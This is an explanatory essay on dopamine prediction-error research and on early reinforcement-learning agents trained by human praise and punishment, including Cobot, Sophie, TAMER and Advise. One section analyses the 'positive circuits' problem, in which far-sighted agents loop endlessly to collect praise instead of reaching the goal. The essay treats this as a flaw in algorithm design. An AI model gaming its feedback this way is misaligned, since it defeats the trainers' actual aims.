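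In the table, the error at the light after long training is +10, which is also the value of the light. The two are equal because the monkey expected no reward just before the light came on, and they differ only when there is an expectation to subtract. A burst at an unannounced cue is therefore no evidence for surprise over value, or for value over surprise. The same is true of a trainer's first reaction to a dog they know nothing about, if they start from a forecast of zero.

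The fit is worse when the timing of the reward changes. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, studied monkeys that were learning to associate pictures with juice. When juice came half a second late, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived, as the TD error predicts. When juice came half a second early, the neurons fired at once but did not dip later. The values in the table would give +10 for the early juice and then −10 at the usual time, because juice is still forecast for that moment. If we assume instead that the monkey takes the early juice to mean the trial is over, the later dip disappears from the prediction, but so does the burst, since 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Steep discounting brings some of the burst back. So even in this simple task, the prediction depends on what the theorist assumes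 the monkey believes, which critics of the theory have stressed.

The reward in the formula is also subjective. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) describes recordings from two monkeys that received juice drops of up to 12 different sizes at unpredictable moments. The size of the neurons' response followed each monkey's utility curve, which the experimenters had measured separately. So the brain converts the amount of juice into something like subjective value before it subtracts the expected reward.

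### Switching dopamine on and off

Recordings can't show that dopamine bursts cause learning. From about 2010 researchers could test this with optogenetics, in which they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and switch them on or off through an optical fibre. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) activated dopamine neurons in mice for about 200 milliseconds, as long as a natural burst, and found that this was enough to make the mice repeat an action.

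That result would also make sense if dopamine were simply pleasant. Blocking gives a sharper test because, under the theory, the sound goes unlearned for lack of an error. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) supplied the missing error by stimulating dopamine neurons in rats when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the added cue. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls this experiment an "instant classic" and also describes the reverse manipulation, in which Chang and colleagues briefly silenced dopamine neurons and the rats learned as if a reward had been disappointing.

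A larger reward also unblocks learning, so the rats may instead have learned about the cue because the stimulation made the same food seem better. On that account, the extra dopamine changes how good the reward seems, and the brain works out the error somewhere else. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer experiment that separates the two explanations. Its results favour dopamine as the error itself.

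*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) reports that dopamine activity in mice followed the predicted value of their choice before the outcome and the prediction error after it. Switching the dopamine neurons on or off after the outcome changed what the mice chose later, but doing so before the outcome did not.

It is less clear what animals learn from the prediction error. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which rats received dopamine stimulation while learning which events follow which. If the stimulation only added value, the cues before it should have become attractive in their own right. They didn't, and the rats instead learned to connect each cue with whatever came next, whether food or another neutral cue. These results are still consistent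 with a signal that responds to the unexpected, but not with one that only updates a running estimate of how good things are.

### Evidence from people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in a healthy person's midbrain, so most of the human evidence is indirect. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, not dopamine. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* (2023) describes work that combined fMRI with PET, which uses a radioactive tracer to estimate dopamine release. People with more activity in the midbrain and ventral striatum during a task with money at stake also released more dopamine. This makes fMRI a reasonable stand-in for measuring dopamine release, although PET is far too slow to detect a 200-millisecond burst.

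Pessiglione and colleagues (2006), in *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, came closer to a causal test by giving people drugs that raise or block dopamine while they learned which symbols paid money. People given the dopamine-raising drug chose the better-paying symbol more often and had larger prediction errors in the striatum.

Kishida and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine directly in patients who played an investment game while having electrodes implanted for Parkinson's disease. They found that the signal reflected how the outcome compared both with what the player expected and with what a different bet would have earned, a comparison close to regret. A single chemical signal may therefore have more than one baseline.

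EEG, which records voltages on the scalp, is fast enough to follow single events. About a quarter of a second after good feedback, the voltage over the front and middle of the head is slightly more positive than after bad feedback. Researchers call this difference the reward positivity and suspect that it reflects positive prediction errors. If so, it should move from the feedback to the cue during learning, as the dopamine bursts did in monkeys.

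Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, tested this in 73 adults. In each of 240 trials, participants chose between two symbols and then saw "Correct" or "Incorrect". The better symbol was correct 80% of the time in one pair and 70% in the other. In the first half of the trials, the voltage averaged 3.45 microvolts after "Correct" and 1.92 after "Incorrect". In the second half, these averages fell to 1.73 and 1.10, and the difference between them was no longer significant. The voltage when the symbols appeared rose from −2.7 microvolts in the first half to −1.5 in the second.

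This looks like the transfer in the monkeys, but only half of it. If "Correct" counts as 1 and "Incorrect" as 0, someone who expects 0.5 has errors of +0.5 and −0.5, and someone who has learned to expect 0.8 has errors of +0.2 and −0.8. The gap between the two errors is 1 in both cases, so a full prediction error would keep the same gap throughout learning. The shrinking gap makes sense only if the reward positivity tracks positive errors but not negative ones, as Gao and colleagues propose.

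Their comparison of fast and slow learners is harder to interpret. The faster half of the participants, who were already choosing correctly 90% of the time in the first half of the trials, showed no significant difference between their responses to good and bad feedback in either half. Gao and colleagues suggest that the signal had moved to the symbols before they could detect it, possibly within the first 60 trials. They could be right, but the result would look the same if these participants had never had the signal. The change at the symbols also has a rival explanation. Some researchers think the reward positivity responds to anything important, good or bad, which would make it a signal of unsigned surprise. Talmi and colleagues found a reward positivity after an unexpected physical punishment.

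### Ramps towards an expected reward

The monkeys' dopamine neurons did not respond when a fully expected reward arrived. In 2013, however, Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum rises steadily as a rat approaches an expected reward. This looks more like a signal of value, which also rises as the reward gets closer, than a signal of surprise.

In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri explains why a lasting ramp is a problem for the TD error. A positive error late in the run raises the value of the places just before it. On the next run the rat expects more when it gets there, so the late error shrinks. After enough runs the ramp should flatten.

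To test whether dopamine tracks value or change in value, Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard put mice in a virtual corridor with a reward at the end and sometimes teleported them forwards or backwards. A forward jump should raise dopamine to a new level and keep it there if dopamine tracks value, but cause only a brief spike if it tracks change. Uchida recounts in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that forward jumps caused brief increases and backward jumps brief decreases. So the ramps seem to reflect how fast value is rising, although this doesn't yet explain why they last.

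The brain might produce lasting ramps if it has two sets of values. One set builds up slowly from experience, as in the table. The other is quick and comes from knowing where the reward is and how far away. The quick values help set the target for learning, but the brain subtracts only the slow ones, because those are the values it is trying to correct.

If four places lead to a reward of 10 and each step of delay halves its worth, the correct values are 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10. Early on, the quick values are correct and the slow values are all zero. If the target averages the two, the errors ramp up over the three steps towards the last place, from about 0.6 to 1.25 to 2.5. Once the slow values are also correct, every error is zero.

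On this account ramps do flatten, but much more slowly than the animal learns the route. Guru and colleagues (2020), in *Ramping activity in midbrain dopamine neurons signifies the use of a cognitive map*, found something like this in mice that ran back and forth between a large and a small reward. The ramps appeared within a few runs, faded over many sessions, and came back when the experimenters changed the rewards. These results predate the two-value model, so fitting them is a weak test of it. A stronger test would be to stimulate the fibres from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons. In the model these fibres carry only the quick values, so stimulating them should excite the neurons without the later inhibition that a subtracted term would cause.

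Dopamine ramps also depend on the pace of the task. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found them in mice only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial itself. An explanation based on distance alone would have to be extended to cover this.

### Looking back for causes

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022), from Namboodiri's group, proposes a more radical alternative, a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this model, when dopamine marks an event as meaningful, the learner looks back for cues that preceded it more often than chance would explain, and converts the result into a prediction. For example, someone who gets sick after eating at a new restaurant can trace the sickness back to the restaurant and avoid it in future, without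 having continually forecast their health all evening.

In ordinary conditioning tasks, ANCCR and the TD error predict much the same dopamine activity. Jeong and colleagues ran experiments to distinguish them and reported that the results favoured ANCCR. Uchida replies that they tested only simple versions of the TD model. He also says that ANCCR does not reproduce the spikes in the teleport experiment, and that it needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward is missing after a cue that signalled a 90% chance of it than after one that signalled a 10% chance.

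Namboodiri's strongest complaint is that theorists can choose which situations the animal distinguishes, and can add a second set of values when the first fails, so some version of the TD model will fit almost anything. The early-juice problem and the two-value account of ramps are examples of this flexibility. The complaint makes it hard to credit the whole family of TD models with each success, but it is much weaker against a specific prediction, such as the direction of the spike after a teleport.

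### Movement, or more than value

Animals also move when they expect or receive a reward. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) held mice's heads still and used force sensors to pick up movements too small to see. Some dopamine neurons fired when a mouse pushed forwards and others when it pushed backwards, including when no reward was involved. Force and licking accounted for the changes in firing that researchers usually attribute to the size, probability or absence of a reward. Stimulating the neurons changed how hard the mice pushed but had no effect on learning.

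This is a serious challenge, because most earlier experiments did not measure such small movements. But it must also account for the unblocking experiments, where a burst changed what rats did later, when the laser was off. A McGill-led study also conflicts with it on movement. According to Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller*, fast dopamine bursts did not change the speed or strength of movements, while restoring the steady background level did help. Different tasks and different groups of dopamine neurons may explain part of the conflict.

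Dopamine neurons aren't all alike. Dudhabhate and Costa write that the classic pattern is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, in the striatum. Even there, the pattern can be incomplete. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) reports that in the nucleus accumbens of mice, responses to a cue grew over 800 trials but, contrary to the prediction in the table, responses to the reward did not shrink significantly.

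Other findings suggest that dopamine carries errors about things other than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue follows another, before either cue was linked to food. Release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cue and, later, errors in predicting the reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) describe dopamine signals for "action prediction errors", which depend on how unexpected the animal's own action is and can strengthen a habit whether or not the result is good. Technology Networks reports that the group is now testing whether habits still form without this signal.

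These disputes matter less than they seem to for the question of what feedback measures. ANCCR, the two-value model and the errors about neutral cues all include a comparison with something the animal has learned, and only the movement account does not.

### A circuit that subtracts

Uchida's group has since looked for where the subtraction happens. In the October 2025 preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues replaced the reward with a pulse of light that stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. Mice smelled one of two odours, one of which was usually followed by the pulse. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at that odour and to dip when the expected pulse did not come. Both effects were small, at about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

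The training also changed the D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, whose activity behaved as a stored value should. They responded more and more to the odour that came before the pulse and kept responding while the mouse waited, but they did not react to the dopamine itself.

The experimenters then stimulated the D1 neurons directly, in various patterns, and measured dopamine. Dopamine spiked when the neurons switched on and dipped when they switched off. During steady stimulation it settled slightly below its resting level, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. A pure measure of change would have settled at zero. When value stays constant and no reward arrives, the TD error settles at γV − V, which is −1 for a value of 10 and a discount of 0.9. The circuit responded this way in mice with no odour training, so the subtraction seems to be built into it.

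To check this with real rewards, Campbell and colleagues trained mice with water and then temporarily silenced the same region. Dopamine neurons responded much more than before to water that the odour had predicted, but no more than before to unpredicted water. Without the stored value, the neurons responded to the expected water as if it were a surprise. The mice moved their mouths more after both kinds of water, so movement can't explain the difference.

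In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) collected reactions from other neuroscientists. Kauê Costa wanted evidence that the stimulation changes what mice choose, since the researchers had looked only at their faces. Namboodiri said that the result does not completely rule out ANCCR, which also compares the present state with the previous one. Nathaniel Daw noted that nobody yet knows how the brain determines the value of a reward.

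### From a burst to a "good"

If this circuit works as Campbell and colleagues describe, the brain holds three quantities at once: the incoming reward, a stored value that predicts it, and the difference between them, which is the prediction error. So even perfect evidence that dopamine carries the prediction error would not show which of the three a person draws on when they say "good" or press a button.

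The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into liking, which is the pleasure of getting something, wanting, which is the pull towards it, and learning about what predicts it. Rats with almost no dopamine will starve beside a full bowl if nobody feeds them. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson reported that such rats still licked their lips at sugar like normal rats, so liking had survived without the dopamine signal that is supposed to carry the prediction error.

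Wanting depends more on dopamine, though not every form of it does. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, suppressed dopamine pathways in rats that had learned to press a lever for food. A cue for food no longer made the rats press more, but they still went to the food cup. Wanting can also continue when the results are plainly bad. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) describes mice that kept stimulating their own dopamine neurons even though they got foot shocks for it.

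Even a simple behavior can fail to track the dopamine signal. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), one group of mice always got a reward after a cue and another got it half the time. Among the mice that learned, dopamine rose by about the same amount at the cue (0.31 and 0.28), but the first group licked 4.5 times a second in anticipation and the second only 1.65 times. Two mice in the second group never learned to lick in anticipation, yet their dopamine still responded to the cue. Inferring the dopamine signal from the licking would have given badly wrong results, and a rating out of ten is much further removed from the reward system than licking is.

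Songbirds offer the nearest animal equivalent to judging a performance. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) describe experiments in which birds heard a distorted version of some of their own syllables as they sang. Certain dopamine neurons went quiet after the distorted syllables and fired after the clean ones, as if each syllable had been worse or better than the bird expected. But the bird is grading itself in order to sing better, whereas a trainer grades somebody else to change that learner, not the trainer's own forecast.

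The owner in the earlier example shouts every day at a dog that runs through the flower bed. After a month, their prediction error at the sight of another flattened tulip should be close to zero, and they have nothing left to learn. But they still dislike it and want it to stop. A routine run along the wall path would also cause no surprise, and the owner might still say "good dog" because they are pleased that the tulips are intact or want the habit to last. A dopamine recording from the owner would be nearly flat in both cases.

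## The first agents trained by people, 2001 to 2013

People began training computer programs with praise and punishment around 2000. Most designers treated the feedback as reward, which let them use existing reinforcement learning methods almost unchanged.

### Cobot

One of the first such programs was Cobot, which lived in LambdaMOO, an online text world set in a mansion where people chatted in different rooms. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room. In May 2000 its designers, led by Charles Isbell at AT&T Labs, set it to act unprompted every few minutes. Its nine possible actions included suggesting a topic, introducing two people, commenting on how quiet the room was, starting a "roll call" (a local game in which everyone who agrees with a remark joins in), and staying silent.

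Anyone present could reward or punish Cobot by typing a command. Hugs and spanks, which users already exchanged for fun, counted as weaker rewards and punishments. Cobot attributed each signal to its latest unprompted action, learned separate preferences for each user, and combined the preferences of whoever was in the room. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports 3,171 feedback events from 254 users over five months. Cobot took 63,123 actions in that time, so about 19 in 20 got no response.

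Cobot learned what its keenest trainers liked, but its average reward fell over the five months, which normally means a learner is failing. One of those trainers, User M, gave feedback 594 times, and Cobot's policy for User M ended up choosing roll calls 99% of the time. User M still gave feedback less and less often. Isbell and colleagues suggest that feedback declined because users got bored with things they had once enjoyed, and because satisfied users stopped giving feedback of either kind.

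If User M was reporting surprise, we would expect the praise to fade, as with the dog whose detour became a habit. But we would also expect harsher punishment for mistakes as they became rarer. If a roll call is worth 1 to User M and everything else is worth 0, User M should expect 0.99 once Cobot chooses roll calls 99% of the time, and any other action should earn −0.99. According to Isbell and colleagues, satisfied users also stopped punishing the occasional mistake, which surprise alone doesn't explain. They may have decided that Cobot had learned what they wanted, or they may just have been tired of it.

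Some of the feedback may not have been about Cobot's actions. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes users who competed for a higher place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates. One of them might have hugged Cobot to move up the list, and Cobot would still have counted the hug as a reward for its last remark.

### The kitchen game

A few years later Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, at the MIT Media Lab, built a game to study how people train. Players had to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could drag the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They could also click on an object in the kitchen to show what the message was about, but the learning program ignored the object and treated every message as ordinary reward.

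*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) describes the first 18 players. Thomaz and Breazeal had expected feedback to taper off, as it had with Cobot, but the number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of a session. Many players said they gave more feedback once they concluded it was helping. A short game with a new kind of learner may end before a trainer gets bored or satisfied. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several other reports of tapering, but note that fatigue could explain those too.

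Many players clicked on an object to praise it when they wanted the robot to use it next, which the designers had not planned for. If their feedback had been about the past, it would have referred to the object the robot had just used. The clearest cases were messages about an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, since no step in the recipe leaves either of them there. Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one such message, although the instructions had told everyone that they could only give feedback and could not tell Sophie what to do.

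This kind of praise is an instruction, and it misleads a program that treats it as reward. If the robot has just put the eggs in the wrong place and the player praises the bowl, the program learns to repeat the mistake. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore added a separate channel for guidance. Before acting, the robot now looked at the objects it might act on next, and the player could right-click one of them to steer its choice. They report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) that a second group of players trained this version significantly better on several measures.

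### More praise than punishment

Most players also praised much more than they punished, even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was doing almost everything wrong. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 players in the kitchen game praised more often than they punished in that quarter, and that 69.8% of all messages were positive. The paper also reports that 45 of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts.

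If a trainer's forecasts are correct on average, their prediction errors should average zero. The 69.8% alone does not contradict this, because seven praises of size 3 and three scoldings of size 7 also add up to zero. But for the other 46 trainers, Knox and Stone compared the sums as well as the counts. A learner that keeps doing better than an outdated forecast would produce a positive total, which could explain some of this. It does not explain eight of the Tetris trainers well, because they gave more praise than punishment to programs that never got good enough to clear ten lines in a game.

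Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people feel bad about punishing and want to encourage the learner. When they later gave people a separate button for encouragement, people used the ordinary channel to encourage less often. They also suggest that punishment seemed not to work. Sophie's program showed no reaction to a punishment until the program returned to the same situation, which could take a long time, so players may have felt ignored and stopped punishing.

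### Circling for praise

A surplus of praise is a problem if a program adds it up as reward. Suppose a trainer gives an average of +0.5 per step for anything that looks reasonable and +5 for reaching the goal, which is three steps away. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the praise stops. If the program can instead walk in a circle forever, it compares the total reward from reaching the goal with the total from circling, and both depend on the discount factor γ.

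| Discount factor | Go to the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.9 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 for the first step | 0.5 for the first step |

The program circles when γ = 0.99. If γ = 1, the total reward for circling is infinite, so no bonus at the goal could outweigh it. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Other researchers call such loops positive reward cycles, and the loops appeared again years later in reward models trained on people's choices between behaviours.

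Knox and Stone tested this with the records of 19 people who had successfully trained the simulated car. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and had a new program maximise the feedback the model predicted. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The programs with γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than those with γ = 0, but never reached the top of the hill. All five that Knox and Stone watched were going round in circles.

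These people had trained a program that looked only at immediate feedback, so they might have trained a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 people taught a robot to navigate a small maze, each with one of five discount factors (γ). The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot reached the goal. Trainers adapted, and with γ at 0.99 or 1 most punished more than they praised. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with positive total feedback, including half of the models from people who had mostly punished.

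Earlier designers had avoided the worst of this without identifying it. Reinforcement learning programs usually have a discount factor of at least 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7 and Sophie's was 0.75. One project with a prosthetic arm also discounted future praise steeply. Its factor was 0.99, but each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so praise one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

Another repair is to keep the program far-sighted but remove the ending. When the robot reaches the goal, it goes back to the start and keeps collecting feedback as part of the same task. The robot then learns to prefer the loop through the goal if the trainer praises it more than the alternatives. Robots with γ = 0.99 learned the maze well in this version. Far-sightedness lets the trainer communicate a goal and not only a route, so the robot can find another way if someone blocks the first one. But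 the repair worked less well when the program mostly updated its estimates for places near the robot's current position, as many practical programs do.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone's TAMER had already taken short-sightedness to its limit in 2009 by setting γ to 0. It works in three steps.

1. It decides which action each signal is about. People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so TAMER divides the signal among recent actions according to how likely each one is to be the target. If the first of two recent actions is three times as likely as the second, a +1 becomes +0.75 for the first and +0.25 for the second.
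2. It fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any situation, including ones the trainer has never commented on.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

Future praise can't lead a TAMER learner to go in circles, because the learner doesn't count it when choosing an action. It will still circle if the trainer praises a step around the circle more than the step that leaves it. The drawback is that the trainer has to give the right feedback on each important choice separately, since the program doesn't take into account where the route leads.

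TAMER assumes that the trainer's feedback for an action depends only on the situation. However, Knox and Stone expected a trainer's standards to shift during a session, and recommended giving more weight to recent feedback. This helps if the standards drift slowly, but the program still cannot distinguish a worse action from a higher expectation when praise declines, and a TAMER robot can unlearn good behaviour as its trainer's praise fades.

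Later versions replaced the simple prediction model with a neural network. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that a program trained this way outperformed its trainers at the task. People can evidently judge behaviour they could not produce themselves.

Some researchers have since tried to replace the button with brain recordings. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that use the trainer's EEG response to a learner's mistakes as feedback. It also describes an EEG response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after an event and depends on how rare the event is. Researchers associate this response with surprise. A program that treated it as praise would reward surprise whether the event was good or bad, so it could count a rare disaster as a success.

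### Feedback as evidence

The Advise system, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, doesn't use feedback as a quantity to collect or predict. It counts how often the trainer has called an action right or wrong and calculates the probability that the action is the best one. This approach is called policy shaping. If Δ is the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the probability that any one signal is correct, then

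P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98.5%. A "right" and a "wrong" cancel out and leave 50%. More praise only raises the probability towards 100%, so the program gains nothing by going round in a circle to get the same praise again.

Advise learns nothing from silence, although trainers are often silent. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), which Robert Loftin and colleagues developed soon afterwards, also treats feedback as evidence about the right action, but it accounts for the trainer's habits. If a trainer praises half of all correct actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, they are silent after 50% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, the probability that an action met with silence was right is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. For a trainer who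 praises 90% of correct actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, that probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%.

SABL can estimate these habits during training, along with the behaviour the trainer wants. If the trainer rarely responds to actions that other evidence shows to be correct, the program starts to treat silence as approval. This could have helped Cobot, whose users stopped giving feedback when they were satisfied.

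But both systems assume that an action is either always right or always wrong. If the owner of the flower-bed dog praises its first three detours round the lawn because they are an improvement, Advise assigns a 98.5% probability to the detour being the best route. Three later scoldings, after the dog has discovered the wall path, only lower that probability to 50%. TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that feedback doesn't depend on what the learner usually does, which later experiments on trainers contradicted.

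### Adding up prediction errors

It might seem that treating feedback as reward was the basic mistake. Whether it is depends on what the trainer reports. Suppose a trainer reports a TD error at every step, and the learner adds these errors up as if they were rewards. For an episode of three steps that starts in situation s₀, the signals are

f₁ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

f₂ = r₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)

f₃ = r₃ − V(s₂)

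The last line has no next value because the episode is over. The learner discounts the second signal by γ and the third by γ², which gives

f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ − V(s₀)

Each forecast along the way is added to the total feedback when the learner arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves. These forecasts cancel, leaving the true return minus the starting forecast. The learner can't change the starting forecast during the episode, so the policy that collects the most feedback also has the highest return. This holds for episodes of any length, even if the forecasts are wrong, because a wrong V still cancels in the sum.

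The dog can therefore still identify the best route from its totals, as long as it compares routes against the same starting forecast. A dog that always runs through the flower bed collects zero per run, but it would collect 6 − 2 = 4 by trying the detour and 10 − 2 = 8 by trying the wall path. The owner may have subtracted a different forecast from this week's detour than from last month's flower bed run, so those two totals may not be comparable.

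The cancellation is a case of a result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Designers often add small extra rewards to speed up learning, such as points for getting closer to a goal, and these can change which behaviour is best. Ng and his colleagues showed that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the situation. It works like height on a hill. The learner gets points for climbing and loses the same number when it comes back down, so (without discounting) a walk that ends where it started earns nothing. They also proved that no other kind of extra reward is safe for every task. A TD error is the true reward plus an F whose potential is V, so a trainer who reports TD errors is doing potential-based reward shaping without knowing it.

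In the 1999 proof Φ is fixed, but a trainer's forecasts change as they watch. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the proof to potentials that change over time, provided that the number added when the learner arrives somewhere is the same number subtracted when it leaves. If an owner adds 6 when the dog reaches the lawn, then becomes more pessimistic and subtracts only 5 when it leaves, the dog keeps an extra point.

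### A loop that pays

Suppose the trainer now withholds negative feedback. A dog can run from the back door to the lawn, then to the end of the wall, and from there either to its bowl, which is worth 10, or back to the door. The dog often wanders off before reaching the bowl, so the trainer's forecast is 4 at the door, 6 on the lawn and 9 at the end of the wall. Future rewards are not discounted.

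| Step | Complete error | Praise only | Two buttons, +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to lawn | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Lawn to wall | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Wall back to door | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total for one lap** | **0** | **+5** | **+1** |

The last step to the bowl earns 10 − 9 = +1, so going straight there earns 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 in complete errors, which is the bowl's 10 minus the starting forecast of 4. A lap adds nothing to this total. If the owner only praises, each lap adds 5, so the dog can always earn more by taking another lap before going to the bowl. Even with a discount factor of 0.75, like Sophie's, circling forever from the end of the wall would be worth about 5.5, against 1 for the bowl. A TAMER learner would go to the bowl, because the immediate +1 is more than the 0 for turning back.

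Prediction errors are therefore safe to add up as reward only when they are complete. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, without a human trainer, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles near the start.

The two-button column shows that a lap can be profitable even when the owner responds honestly to every step, because the buttons record a drop of 5 as no worse than a rise of 2. An owner who adds +1 to every signal to be encouraging also produces a profit, of 3 per lap. That extra point would not harm a learner that only compares the actions available in one place, because it raises all of them equally.

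Silence does little harm if it is random. If an owner responds to a random half of all steps, good and bad alike, every route earns half its total on average, and the best route stays the best. Silence does damage when it falls mainly on the bad steps. Punishing too strongly also stops praise and scolding from cancelling out over a lap, but it makes the total negative instead of positive. If scoldings count 2.25 times as much as praise, like losses in prospect theory, a lap totals −6.25 and the dog won't circle. But the dog would also avoid a good route with a temporary setback, since a forecast that drops by 3 and then recovers would take 3.75 off that route's total.

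In a maze where the only aim is to arrive quickly, complete prediction errors could not add up to a positive total around a loop, yet 35 feedback models had loops with positive totals. The models are imperfect records of the feedback, because they spread each signal over several steps and combine different stages of training, when the trainer's expectations may have differed. Still, the fitting alone is unlikely to have produced so many of these loops. Most of these trainers were probably not giving complete prediction errors, but they could have been reporting value, or surprise with most of the disappointment left out.

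## Mood ratings and prediction errors, from 2014

The maze trainers' feedback was hard to interpret because nobody knew what they expected from the robot at each step. A person's expectations are much easier to know with gambles. If a coin toss pays £2 or nothing, a person who understands it should expect £1 on average, and an experimenter can check whether that £1 affects the rating the person gives a few seconds later.

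Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people in a brain scanner 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. For example, they could take a guaranteed £0, or gamble on winning £0.65 or losing £0.36. If they gambled, they saw the result six seconds later. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to answer "How happy are you at this moment?", and the researchers scored the answer from 0 to 100.

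The participants' initial £20 grew to £28.51 on average, but their happiness didn't grow with it. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance. This looks like a small hedonic treadmill, but people who simply enjoyed each payout and then forgot about it would also finish no happier than they began. To tell these apart, Rutledge and his colleagues fitted an equation to each person's ratings:

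happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. If they gambled, EV is the gamble's expected value and RPE is the reward prediction error, the payout minus EV. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ give the effect of each in points of happiness per pound, and w₀ is the person's baseline mood. Here γ is a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of older trials, not the discount factor applied to future rewards. It averaged 0.61, so a win from five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a win just now. On average the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

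### One rating, step by step

Suppose a player has a baseline of 50, a forgetting factor of 0.6, and made-up weights of 6 for certain rewards, 4 for expected values and 8 for prediction errors. She rates her happiness after these three trials:

| Trial | What happened | CR | EV | RPE | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took a certain £0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Gambled on £2 or nothing, got nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
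| 3 | Gambled on winning £3 or losing £1, won £3 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 1 |

Her rating is

50 + 6 × (0.36 × 0.5) + 4 × (0.6 × 1 + 1) + 8 × (0.6 × (−1) + 2)

= 50 + 1.1 + 6.4 + 11.2 = 68.7

The expected value has its own positive weight, so the rating is not a pure prediction error. We can see how much of the expectation she subtracts by rearranging the terms for a single gamble:

w₂ × EV + w₃ × (payout − EV) = w₃ × payout − (w₃ − w₂) × EV

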